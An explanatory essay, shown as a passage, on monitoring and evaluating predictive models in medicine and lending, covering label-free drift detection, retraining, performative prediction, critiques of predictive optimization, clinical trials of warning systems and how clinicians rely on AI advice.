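Detectron did better than D3M in two of the three tests, but it needs the original training data and has to train new models during use. D3M needs neither, so a hospital could run it on software it had bought if the vendor had built it in. D3M's results for heart patients varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points.

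Nguyen and colleagues also trained models to predict which hospital patients would die within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 performed almost as well on later patients, and D3M seldom raised an alarm. When they trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test data, performance clearly fell. D3M and all the other methods detected this, which suggests that the shift was easy to find.

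The proof that D3M works assumes that the same facts about a patient still lead to the same outcome, which rules out concept shift. It also limits how much the population may change. Even when these conditions hold, the method can fail if the original system is poorly trained, because the alternatives may already disagree with it on familiar cases as much as they do on new ones. D3M is then barely more likely to detect a real decline than to raise a false alarm, however many cases it examines.

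### Why no label-free method can catch everything

Suppose the invented embolism system from the first section now flags 500 of every 1,000 patients, up from 270. If the mix of patients has changed but 33% of flagged patients still have an embolism, the system's error rate has risen from 19% to 34%. If embolisms have instead become more common, while sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same, the error rate has fallen to 16%. The flags are the same in both cases, so the hospital can't tell which has happened by analyzing them.

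Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) give a general proof, in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, that the same unlabelled data are compatible with different error rates unless an assumption about the shift determines the chance of the outcome for each kind of case. The data show only how common each kind of case is now. A method that is always right under covariate shift must therefore sometimes be wrong under label shift, and vice versa.

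Label-free measures cannot detect a pure concept shift. Using data on 1.37 million loans from an American lender, Solozobov changed only the relation between the applicants' data and repayment. Four such measures, including the PSI of the inputs and of the scores, did not change in any period. This was inevitable, because none of the four uses repayment data. If a recession makes borrowers with the same income and debts default twice as often, a bank that checks only its applications will not detect the change.

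Label-free estimates can still be useful when their assumptions are roughly true. In a simple method proposed by Garg and colleagues, if a system was right on 90% of old cases, they find the confidence level that 90% of those cases exceeded. If only 82% of new cases exceed it, they estimate that the system is now right 82% of the time. On a range of image and text data, this was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) describes a method for gradual shifts that also measures the uncertainty of its estimate and selects the cases where true labels would help most. A hospital that can afford 50 expert diagnoses a month could use it to decide which patients to check.

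### Has the population changed, or has the data broken?

The same change in the inputs can also come from a data fault. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music streaming service that predicts which customers will cancel. If recorded listening falls, customers may be losing interest and about to leave. But the software may instead have failed to match customers with their listening records and entered zero, in which case they are no more likely to leave than before.

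Existing methods for estimating performance without new labels assume one explanation or the other. Reweighting the old cases is right if the population has changed. Optimal transport pairs current customers with old ones and carries over the old outcomes, which is right if only the recording has changed. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| What happened | Assuming no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
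|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half of the records wrongly became zero | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Choosing the wrong explanation was worse than assuming that nothing had changed, and when both things happened, neither method worked.

Leest and colleagues use technical records, such as a log of failed matches, to identify the fault. They then reproduce the fault in old data with known outcomes and reweight those data to match the current population, using only variables the fault doesn't affect. They measure the system's performance on these data, then repeat the test without the fault to see how much a repair would help. If a laboratory sends lactate results an hour late, as in the earlier example, a hospital could delete lactate values from past patients' records at the rate they are now missing when the formula runs, and count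 how many more cases the formula would have missed.

This method usually gave the most accurate estimates. When the churn data had missing values, the average error in the estimated F1 score was 6.8 points out of 100, compared with 9.9 for reweighting and 11.2 for assuming no change. For loan defaults, however, assuming no change was slightly more accurate, at 2.9 points against 3.4.

A simulated twelve-week example shows that the size of a fault is a poor guide to its importance. In week 6, many customers' profiles failed to load, but repairing this would have helped little, while correcting a fault in the payment categories would have helped most. In week 12, replacing outdated listening data would have lowered the F1 score. The method missed a sharp decline in week 8, when the share of customers who cancelled nearly doubled for reasons the researchers did not establish. The researchers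 had introduced all the data faults themselves and, in the main experiments, specified for the method which ones were present, whereas a real hospital would first have to find them.

### What to do after an alarm

Staff should look for the cause before choosing a fix, because the right fix depends on the cause. If the hospital retrains its formula while lactate results are late, the new version will be fitted to data in which a zero can mean either a normal result or a missing one. It will then be wrong again when results arrive on time. While staff look for the cause, they can review more cases by hand or use a more cautious threshold.

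If the data are sound, how much of the model to change depends on the type of drift. A new intercept can correct level drift, in which only the overall risk has changed, but structural drift requires re-estimating some or all of the model. *Learning from drops*, a review of AI for cancer blood tests, also describes fitting a new intercept and slope together, an intermediate step that corrects overly extreme probabilities.

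Re-estimating a whole model can make it worse when new labels are scarce. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* (Ma, Jia and Zhang, 2026) built a model from American school surveys in 2015 and applied it to four later surveys. The model used 14 facts about each student to estimate the chance that the student had reported a suicide attempt in the past year. The AUROC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860, but the model overestimated the average risk in three of the four surveys.

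With 250 new labelled records, refitting the whole model lowered the AUROC by about 0.04. Correcting only the intercept was better in all 50 repetitions. About 10% of students reported an attempt, so 250 records include only about 25 students who did, far too few to re-estimate the effects of 14 facts. Even the intercept correction was unreliable with so few records. The corrected probabilities met the researchers' standard for good calibration in 76% to 88% of repetitions with 1,000 labelled records, and in 92% to 100% with 2,000.

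Retraining worked much better at the Perth hospital, which had about 75,000 emergency visits a year and knew within a short time whether each patient had been admitted. Williams, Sinha and colleagues compared the original model with versions retrained every six months or every three:

| 2018 to 2023 | Never retrained | Every six months | Every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.875 | 0.893 | 0.892 |
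| Calibration error | 0.047 | 0.026 | 0.028 |
| Average error in beds needed per day | 7.4 | 4.0 | 4.5 |

Retraining every three months had no significant advantage over retraining every six months. The error in the predicted number of beds still grew over the years for both retrained versions, even though their AUROC improved. Each retraining used all the past data, so recent changes may have had too little influence.

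Retraining also helped another emergency model, this one for children. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* reports a calibration error of 0.031 with weekly retraining and 0.052 with none. But Ma and colleagues review large studies that found little benefit from retraining suicide risk models. In one of these studies, which covered about 13.1 million visits, the original model stayed accurate and redeveloping it every year gave no consistent improvement.

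Updating a model in response to monitoring may work better than updating it on a fixed schedule. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes a study of a model that predicts kidney injury after a heart procedure. Over six years, monitoring led to one retraining and two recalibrations, and the updated model's probabilities were better calibrated than those of the original model or of one retrained every year. Few such comparisons exist, and *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* argues that academic medicine has no systematic science of retraining.

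The hospital has to keep some recent labelled cases out of any update, because testing the model on the cases used to set its new intercept or retrain it would make it look better than it is. The monitor also needs a new launch error rate, because the old one was measured on the model before the update.

If no update works, the hospital should withdraw the system once it does more harm than the alternative. In the invented embolism example, a missed clot counts as 9 units of harm and a needless scan as 1, so scanning nobody and scanning everybody each cause 900 units per 1,000 patients. If the system declines until it misses 60 of the 100 clots and wrongly flags half of the other 900 patients, it causes 540 + 450 = 990 units, and the hospital would do better to switch it off, even without a replacement.

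## Can an accurate prediction still do harm?

A prediction about a person often changes what happens to that person. A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A hospital that expects a patient to deteriorate may send a doctor who prevents it. Analysts then check the system against outcomes that its predictions helped cause, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether the system helps.

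Economists studied this problem long before computer scientists did. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in their survey *Performative Prediction*, Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an influential economic forecast would change the economy and so make itself wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied that a published forecast can still come true, as long as the outcome responds to it without sudden jumps.

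### When the data depend on the model

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in a paper also titled *Performative Prediction*, brought the idea into machine learning. The risk defined in the first section is an average over a fixed population. They replace it with the performative risk:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z comes from D(θ)

Here θ is the model's settings, Z is a case together with its outcome, and ℓ is the loss. D(θ) is the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when people act on the model with settings θ. Changing θ therefore changes both the predictions and the outcomes.

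A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that result from using the first model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that result from using that other model instead. The stable model and the optimal model can be different.

Suppose half of a bank's applicants are type A and half are type B. At a standard interest rate, 70% of type A and 30% of type B would miss a payment. The bank sets each person's rate according to their predicted risk. Every 10 points of predicted risk above 50% add 2 points to the real risk, and every 10 points below 50% subtract 2. A model trained on old data predicts 70% for type A, so the bank raises their rate, and 74% miss a payment. After retraining, the model predicts 74%, and the real figure becomes 74.8%. With repeated retraining, the prediction settles at 75%. The model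 is then stable, because exactly 75% miss a payment at the resulting interest rate.

The stable model isn't optimal, though. With squared error as the loss, its performative risk is 0.1875. A model that predicted 83.3% for type A and 16.7% for type B would have a lower risk, 0.1833, although only 76.7% of type A would miss a payment. Its predictions would be exaggerated, but they would push the actual rates closer to 0% and 100%, which makes outcomes easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, in contrast to learning. They compare stable models to echo chambers, because a bank that uses one never collects evidence that another model would be better. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable model can be far from optimal.

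Neither model is good for type A customers, since fewer of them would have missed a payment at the standard rate. Performative risk measures only prediction errors, not what happens to the customers.

Calibration doesn't solve the problem either. Imagine a different bank where a predicted risk of 10% leads to terms on which 10% of borrowers default, and a predicted risk of 50% leads to terms on which 50% do. Both predictions are perfectly calibrated, but the bank has five times as many defaults if it uses the higher one. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a model can pass very strict calibration tests on the outcomes it brings about and still have the highest possible performative risk.

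### A correct warning that looks false

Suppose a hospital's system gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk of a serious illness, and 40 of them would fall ill without treatment. Staff treat all 100, which prevents half of the cases, so 20 patients fall ill. The positive predictive value (PPV) in the hospital's records is now 20%, and the stated risk looks twice as high as it should be, even though it was accurate and led to treatment that prevented 20 cases.

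Correcting the probabilities would undo the benefit. If staff treat only patients whose stated risk is above 30%, and the hospital lowers these patients' stated risk to 20%, staff stop treating them and 40 in 100 fall ill. The next correction raises the stated risk to 40%, treatment resumes, and the number falling ill drops back to 20 in 100. No stated risk can be correct here, because the outcome jumps at the treatment threshold, whereas Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon required it to change smoothly with the prediction. Perdomo and colleagues likewise prove that repeated retraining settles when the model affects the data weakly enough and the loss has a suitable shape, but may otherwise never settle.

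Acting on a low predicted risk can also make the prediction false. *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (Zezulka and Genin, 2025) discusses a study from Pittsburgh in the 1990s, in which a model predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with a history of asthma. Doctors had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. If the hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat at home, it would have withdrawn the care that made these patients low-risk. More of them would then have died, which would at least have alerted doctors that something was wrong.

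### A bleak prognosis that confirms itself

The reverse error is harder to notice. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life because of its side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre treats the wrong patients.

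Invented numbers show how this would look in the centre's records. Suppose radiotherapy makes no difference to survival with slow-growing tumours and doubles it with fast-growing ones:

| | Slow-growing | Fast-growing |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Alive after six months if everyone gets radiotherapy | 60 | 40 |
| Alive after six months if only slow-growing tumours get it | 60 | 20 |

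The model predicts 60% survival for one group and 40% for the other. After launch, 20 more patients die within six months, but the AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because survival now differs more between the two groups.

Calibration does change, since the model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 20% did. In the earlier example, the prediction was also 40% and the observed rate 20%, but the gap came from successful treatment. A hospital therefore can't tell from the calibration error alone whether it has helped or harmed its patients. If the cancer centre retrains the model, the new version will correctly predict 20% survival, and both the AUROC and the calibration will look good while the centre continues to withhold radiotherapy.

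Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove several general results for a simple case, with one yes-or-no fact about each patient and a hospital that had previously treated either everybody or nobody. They work out what a change in AUROC means:

| Who gets treatment under the model | Who got it before | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | Nobody | Harmful | Beneficial |
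| High-risk patients | Everybody | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients with good prospects | Nobody | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients with good prospects | Everybody | Harmful | Beneficial |

The model's accuracy before launch isn't in the table because it doesn't affect the answer. If a hospital withdrew a model whenever its AUROC fell, it would sometimes withdraw one that was saving lives.

There is also a proof that if a model is calibrated before and after launch, without any correction in between, using it has not changed outcomes. Either treatment stayed the same, or it changed only for patients whose outcomes it did not affect. Doctors could still use such a model for other things, such as telling a family what to expect.

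These proofs assume that nothing else changed at the same time. The paper contains no patient data, but its simulations with ordinary treatment effects produced harmful models whose AUROC rose, sometimes by more than 0.1. Doctors do use prognosis this way. Scores for small cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, are meant to spare patients with poor prospects from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. Withholding treatment may well be right for those patients, but we can't tell that from the score's accuracy.

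Employment offices could also help make their own predictions come true. Zezulka and Genin describe a dispute, based on a case in Austria, over who should get places in job training. One side wants to reserve them for people at moderate risk of long-term unemployment because it considers training people at high risk a waste. In Swiss data, high-risk workers had been less likely to get into the most effective programmes, although they stood to benefit most. Excluding them would keep many of them unemployed, and officials could take that as proof that the predictions were right.

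### The case against predicting people's futures

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) go further in *Against Predictive Optimization* and argue that a whole class of systems is illegitimate unless its developers can show otherwise. They call this class predictive optimization, which means using machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual and basing a decision about that person on the prediction. The embolism detector falls outside this definition because it looks for a clot that is already there. Smart Check does too, because it estimated whether an application was worth investigating now.

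From 387 reports, articles and web pages they collected 47 possible examples, and chose eight with serious consequences and wide use:

| System | What it predicts | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Re-arrest within two years, or failure to appear in court | Release before trial, or the amount of bail |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Foster care or repeated referrals within two years | Whether to investigate a family |
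| HireVue | Success in a job | Whom to interview or hire |
| EAB Navigate | Whether a student stays enrolled or graduates | Who gets offers of help |
| Upstart | Repayment or future salary | Loans and interest rates |
| Facebook's suicide prediction | Whether an assessor would see a high risk of suicide | Whether to request a welfare check |
| Optum ImpactPro | Health care costs | Places in a programme of extra care |
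| Velogica | Death, or the lapse of a policy | Life insurance and its price |

They then describe seven flaws that they consider inherent to the approach:

1. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A student may be likely to drop out because of a planned move to another city, and then extra tutoring won't help. A high bail amount, set because of a predicted risk of reoffending, can itself make reoffending more likely.
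2. The label differs from what people care about. COMPAS predicts arrests, which depend partly on where the police patrol, and ImpactPro made the error of treating cost as need.
3. The training population differs from the people the system scores. The Public Safety Assessment, a tool for decisions before trial, drew on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions, but in some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data.
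4. Social outcomes are hard to predict at all. COMPAS, with access to 137 facts about each defendant, was no more accurate than people with little or no legal expertise, and a formula with two facts nearly matched it.
5. When groups have different base rates, no technical adjustment can equalise every error rate.
6. People need a way to challenge a decision, and explaining decisions and reviewing appeals uses up the staff time that the system was supposed to save.
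7. People adapt to the measure. One proposal would have given donated kidneys to the patients likely to live longest with them. Because kidney failure at a younger age would have improved a patient's chance of a transplant, the scheme would have weakened the incentive to look after failing kidneys.

Wang and colleagues find at least partial evidence for all 56 combinations of flaw and system. In 34 of them the evidence is only partial or circumstantial, including all seven for Velogica. Of the 22 with concrete evidence, 12 concern COMPAS and the Allegheny tool, which researchers have studied the most. Wang and colleagues blame many of the gaps on companies' secrecy, which is plausible, but a lack of information can't establish that a flaw is present. Secrecy is a better reason to adopt their proposal that developers should have to answer 27 questions about these flaws before launch, instead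 of leaving critics to prove harm afterwards.

"Inherent" is also too strong a word for some of the flaws. A better label reduced the error caused by using cost as a proxy for need, and a hospital can adjust probabilities to a new base rate. Wang and colleagues agree that developers can address individual criticisms, but argue that each repair takes time and local data, which makes the product less attractive.

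They demand more justification for these systems when the consequences are severe, when a person can't go elsewhere, and when the system imposes a burden such as detention instead of offering an opportunity. A travel agency needs little justification for predicting who wants a holiday.

Wang and colleagues' complaint about human oversight concerns how companies sell these systems. They quote Upstart's claim that over 75% of its loan decisions are fully automated, and Velogica's that people review less than 5% of applications. *The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools*, an article from the same project, argues that vendors promise automation and then, once a tool fails, point to a disclaimer in the small print against using it on its own. Toronto used an AI tool to decide when its beaches were safe for swimming. The developer claimed more than 90% accuracy, but the beaches stayed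 open on most of the days when the water was unsafe. City officials said a person always made the final decision, but did not answer questions about how often anyone had overruled the tool. Epic and the creators of the Allegheny tool gave similar defences. These few cases can't show how common the practice is, but anyone who relies on that defence should be able to say how often people overrule the system, and whether they are right when they do.

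### Human error and scarce help

The main reply to this critique is that human judgement may be worse. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it is noisy, costly and often biased, and that people seldom have to state their goal. Amsterdam's caseworkers, for example, had biases of their own. The COMPAS comparison supports both sides, because untrained people did about as well as the software, but the software gives the same answer every time.

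Fixed rules have problems too. Johnson and Zhang, who defend prediction, describe how governments write eligibility rules for benefits. Officials choose a few facts that seem relevant, such as income and number of children, and divide each into crude categories. Well-organised groups may get their own category added, and often nobody tests whether the rule achieves its purpose. Wang and colleagues reply that simple formulas that staff can work out by hand are as accurate as machine learning on many tasks, and that governments could test their rules.

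The reply that people also make mistakes is a good argument against banning prediction outright. It doesn't justify any particular system, because it leaves open whether people or the system make more mistakes, and who is harmed by them.

Another reply is that if a programme has 100 places and 1,000 applicants, someone has to choose, and a prediction may identify those in greatest danger. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argue that many policy problems resemble deciding whether to take an umbrella, which requires only a forecast because the umbrella has no effect on the rain. Wang and colleagues say they have found no real decision about people that requires only a forecast, because the decision-maker always needs to know what the intervention does.

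Suppose training cuts long-term unemployment from 60% to 50% among people at the highest risk, and from 40% to 20% among people at moderate risk. Giving 100 places to the first group keeps 10 people out of long-term unemployment, while giving them to the second keeps out 20. Choosing the people at highest risk would therefore help fewer of them, even if the forecast were perfect. In the Swiss data, however, training tended to help high-risk workers more, and Zezulka and Genin's analysis suggests that giving them priority would have narrowed the gap between men and women without raising unemployment overall. Prediction can therefore direct scarce help well if someone has first found out who benefits from it.

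### What trials have found

The strongest reply is that some systems have improved people's lives in randomised trials. In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) tested a system that estimates whether a hospital patient will deteriorate within a day. It uses patterns in nurses' records, since nurses who are worried about a patient write more notes and take more measurements. The researchers randomly assigned 74 units in four American hospitals either to show the score as a green, yellow or red icon or to continue usual care. Each health system took part for a year between 2020 and 2022.

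Among 60,893 hospital stays, 181 patients died in the units with the score and 265 in the others. The review service NEJM Journal Watch reports death rates of 0.55% and 0.95%, or one death fewer for every 250 patients. After adjustment for age, illness and other differences, the rate of death was 36% lower in the units with the score (95% interval 22% to 47%). Stays there were also shorter and sepsis slightly rarer, but unexpected transfers to intensive care were 25% more common. Staff may have saved patients by moving them earlier. However, the trial's count includes a death only if it came before any other event in the analysis, so it leaves out patients who first moved unexpectedly to intensive care and died there later. Because the units with the score had more of these transfers, this way of counting could explain part of the difference in deaths.

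The CONCERN score is designed to measure the staff's own suspicion. Such suspicion inflated the test results of Epic's first sepsis model, but here it could be useful, because doctors can see from the icon that a nurse is worried.

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports another trial, in which software read heart tracings and warned doctors about patients at high risk of death. The trial covered 39 doctors and 15,965 patients. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients died in the group with alerts and 4.3% in the group without. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction in the death rate is 1% to 30%, so the true effect could be very small. Most of the benefit was among patients with high-risk tracings, the group the alerts were about. These patients also received more intensive care, but the researchers can't fully explain how the alerts reduced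 deaths.

Other randomised trials found no benefit. *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2026) covered 10,422 visits to an 85-bed heart ward in Virginia, where some beds had a display of each patient's changing risk. The score was informative, since patients with a large spike stayed in hospital twice as long (6.8 days against 3.4), but the display made no difference to the combined rate of deaths, emergency transfers and other serious events. Keim-Malpass and colleagues report that staff moved 11% of patients into or out of the beds with displays, and tended to move sicker patients into them, which weakened the comparison. The trial also required no particular response to the display, but that can't be the whole explanation for the lack of benefit, because CONCERN was also just an icon,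 and the hospitals kept their existing procedures.

*Predicting Patient Deterioration*, a review of warning tools, describes an older trial with 19,116 patients at one American hospital. The trial's alerts were highly specific for death and transfer to intensive care, but sending them to the nurse manager did not change how often either happened.

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed nine studies of AI tools in live use, six of them randomised. The tools consistently improved what staff did. In a trial with 598 sepsis patients, an alert that also notified a pharmacist cut the time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. A trial of a language model with 50 doctors found no improvement in their diagnostic reasoning.

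Four of the nine studies reported fewer deaths, but only the heart-tracing trial was randomised. (The review doesn't include the CONCERN trial.) One of the other three compared 19 hospitals as they introduced a warning system at different times, and estimated that it prevented three deaths per 1,000 eligible patients. Another compared patients whose doctors confirmed a sepsis alert with patients whose doctors didn't. Those groups could differ in many other ways, including how obvious the sepsis was. Evidence on tools that predict pressure sores has the same weakness. *Accuracy and clinical effectiveness of risk prediction tools for pressure injury occurrence* found that the only studies suggesting a benefit were non-randomised and probably at high risk of bias.

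Sepsis alerts may not need machine learning to reduce deaths. In a Saudi Arabian trial described by NEJM Journal Watch, 45 hospital wards with about 60,000 patients switched on a sepsis alert at different, randomly chosen times. The alert used a fixed rule that warned staff when a patient had at least two of three signs. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reports that it reduced deaths in hospital. Some of the benefit of AI alerts may therefore come from systematically prompting staff to look at a patient, whether or not the prompt uses AI. To measure what the AI adds, a hospital would have to compare it with a simple rule as well as with no alert.

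These trials show that predictions about individuals can do good, but they provide much less evidence about the systems that worry Wang and colleagues most. In the hospital trials, staff responded to a high score by paying more attention to a patient who wanted to get better, whereas a judge in a bail hearing can respond to one by sending someone to jail. A trial that counted only later arrests would miss most of the harm of jailing people.

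### Comparing use with non-use

The quantity that all of this evidence tries to estimate is simple to write down:

effect of the system = average harm to people when staff use it − average harm when they don't

Harm here means deaths, needless detention or months without work, not prediction errors. In the radiotherapy example, 120 of 200 patients die within six months when the centre uses the model, compared with 100 of 200 when it doesn't. AUROC rose, so checking it alone would miss the 20 extra deaths.

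Nobody can observe the same patients both with and without the system, so van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly choosing which doctors or teams have access to the model and comparing their patients' outcomes. Comparing the years before and after launch, as planned in Bath, is easier but less reliable. If no trial is possible, a hospital should at least record how treatment changed for each group of patients, because the same change in AUROC can mean benefit or harm depending on who got treatment before.

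Trials that measure deaths also have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 1% to 0.8%, a trial needs about 35,000 patients in each group, and more if it assigns whole wards to each group instead of individual patients. A small hospital can't do this alone, but it could join a trial with others or measure a more common outcome.

Developers can also change what the system predicts. In the hospital example, staff would be better off with two numbers, a 40% risk without treatment and a 20% risk with it. Both remain true when staff act on them, and together they show how much the treatment would help. Zezulka and Genin favour such predictions partly because people with different goals can use them. One official could use the figures to find those in greatest danger, and another to find those who would gain most. But estimating both numbers requires similar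 people who did and didn't get treatment for reasons unrelated to their risk, and ordinary records often contain too few of them. Where a programme has too few places, a lottery among qualified applicants would provide this comparison, because chance alone would decide who got in. Wang and colleagues suggest lotteries as a replacement for prediction, but the results would also show whom the programme helps.

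## Do people decide better when they are told the risk?

Marwala expects systems that report their confidence to help people like the nurse at Elim Hospital, and openness about risk to build public trust. Researchers have tested both ideas by giving people predictions in different forms and comparing what they did. The results are mixed, partly because of simple arithmetic.

### When a confidence level can help

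Suppose a diagnostic system has high confidence in its answers for half of the patients and is right for 90% of them. For the other half, its confidence is low and it is right for 60%, so overall it is right 75% of the time. A doctor working alone is right for 75% of the patients in each half. If the doctor follows the system only when its confidence is high, the two together are right (90 + 75) / 2 = 82.5% of the time, more often than either alone.

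Now suppose the doctor struggles with the same patients as the system, and is right for 85% of the first half and 55% of the second. The system is better in both halves, so the doctor should always follow it, and knowing its confidence level doesn't help. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which users also found the low-confidence cases hard, and their decisions did not improve.

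A less accurate system can even lead to better decisions. Suppose a system is right on 95% of the high-confidence half of cases and only 45% of the other half. Its overall accuracy is 70%, but the first doctor would be right 85% of the time with its help. A 2025 paper on human-AI decisions, also called *Beyond Accuracy*, works out this effect in general. It assumes people know exactly how reliable their own judgement is, which is optimistic.

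### Following wrong advice and ignoring right advice

Over-reliance means following a wrong prediction, and under-reliance means ignoring a right one. To measure them, researchers use only cases where the person's initial answer differed from the system's and one of the two was right. They calculate how often people who were initially wrong switched to the system's answer, and how often people who were initially right kept their own. Ideally both rates would be 100%. Someone who always follows the system's predictions scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

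In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, first alone and then with the chance to change their answers after seeing a language model's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

A 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found severe under-reliance on AI advice. In the 1,384 cases where the dermatologist was wrong and the software was right, dermatologists took the software's advice only 139 times, leaving 1,245 errors uncorrected. In the 569 cases where the dermatologist was right and the software was wrong, they kept their own answer 487 times and switched to a wrong one 82 times.

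Radiologists rated mammograms less accurately when a system suggested the wrong rating, in an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings. The first ten suggestions were all right, which made the system look reliable, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 46% for the most experienced. The researchers supplied the suggestions themselves instead of using a real product, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary work.

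Nevertheless, one of the better replicated findings is that wrong advice lowers accuracy. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the software suggested the correct diagnosis and 40% when it didn't. Training gives some protection. Among 20 residents in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, advanced residents had 91% lower odds than beginners of following a wrong estimate of breast cancer risk.

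The broadest evidence comes from *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which combined 1,955 comparisons. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, so the average person with AI outperformed about 70% of those without it. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. An earlier review by the same team, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), found a gap of 0.23, mostly with older kinds of AI. In that review, the combination outperformed people alone when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Results varied widely between experiments in both reviews, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular hospital.

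### Showing confidence, sources and reasons

People who are shown a confidence level may not use it. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025), eight pathologists read 115 throat biopsies with and without software. The screen showed the software's diagnosis, its confidence as a percentage, and a label of "high" or "low". The pathologists recognised 88.8% of invasive cancers with the software and 82.7% without it.

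In 19 of the 312 assisted readings of cancer slides, the pathologist and the software both missed the cancer. These readings involved the same six slides, all labeled low-confidence. In five of the readings, the pathologist had found the cancer without the software, so the label did not prevent over-reliance. The other slides seem to have been hard for people too. No pathologist saw the software's diagnosis without its confidence, so the study can't show whether the labels prevented other mistakes.

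AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study of ten readers and 100 chest scans with a more encouraging result. The odds that readers used a language model's advice well were 3.8 times as high when the model's confidence was high, perhaps partly because those cases were easier. Persuasive reasoning made readers more likely to accept the model's suggestions, whether right or wrong. In one case, the model proposed the wrong tumour with a convincing description of the scan, and four of five readers accepted the diagnosis.

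Sources had a similar effect on physicians in a study by Chanda and colleagues. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer in 15 of 23 cases where a source seemed to support the model, but in only 2 of 25 where none did. These numbers are small, and physicians who were already unsure may have judged the sources more generously.

Older research gives little reason to expect explanations to help much. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), with more than 1,500 participants, no explanation improved accuracy significantly more than showing the AI's confidence. Explanations helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. In a smaller experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations made people more confident but no more accurate. Participants were right 49.8% of the time after seeing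 the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. They knew the AI had been right about 76% of the time, so they would probably have done much better by always accepting its answer.

The main exception is a randomised experiment with 101 American radiologists. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), gave them 20 cases each and compared three kinds of advice from GPT-4 with no advice:

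| Advice | Gain in accuracy over no advice | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 5.0 points | −1.8 to 11.8 |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 2.5 points | −4.0 to 9.0 |
| Diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 5.3 to 19.2 |

Some of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning may come from better diagnoses. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, in 15 when it gave only an answer, and in 13 when it ranked five possible diagnoses and only the first was counted. But the full list also contained the right diagnosis in 16 cases, and radiologists who saw it did not do significantly better than those without AI. This problem may also affect conformal prediction, which gives people a set of possible answers too. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* points out that the theory doesn't specify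 how a person should choose from the set.

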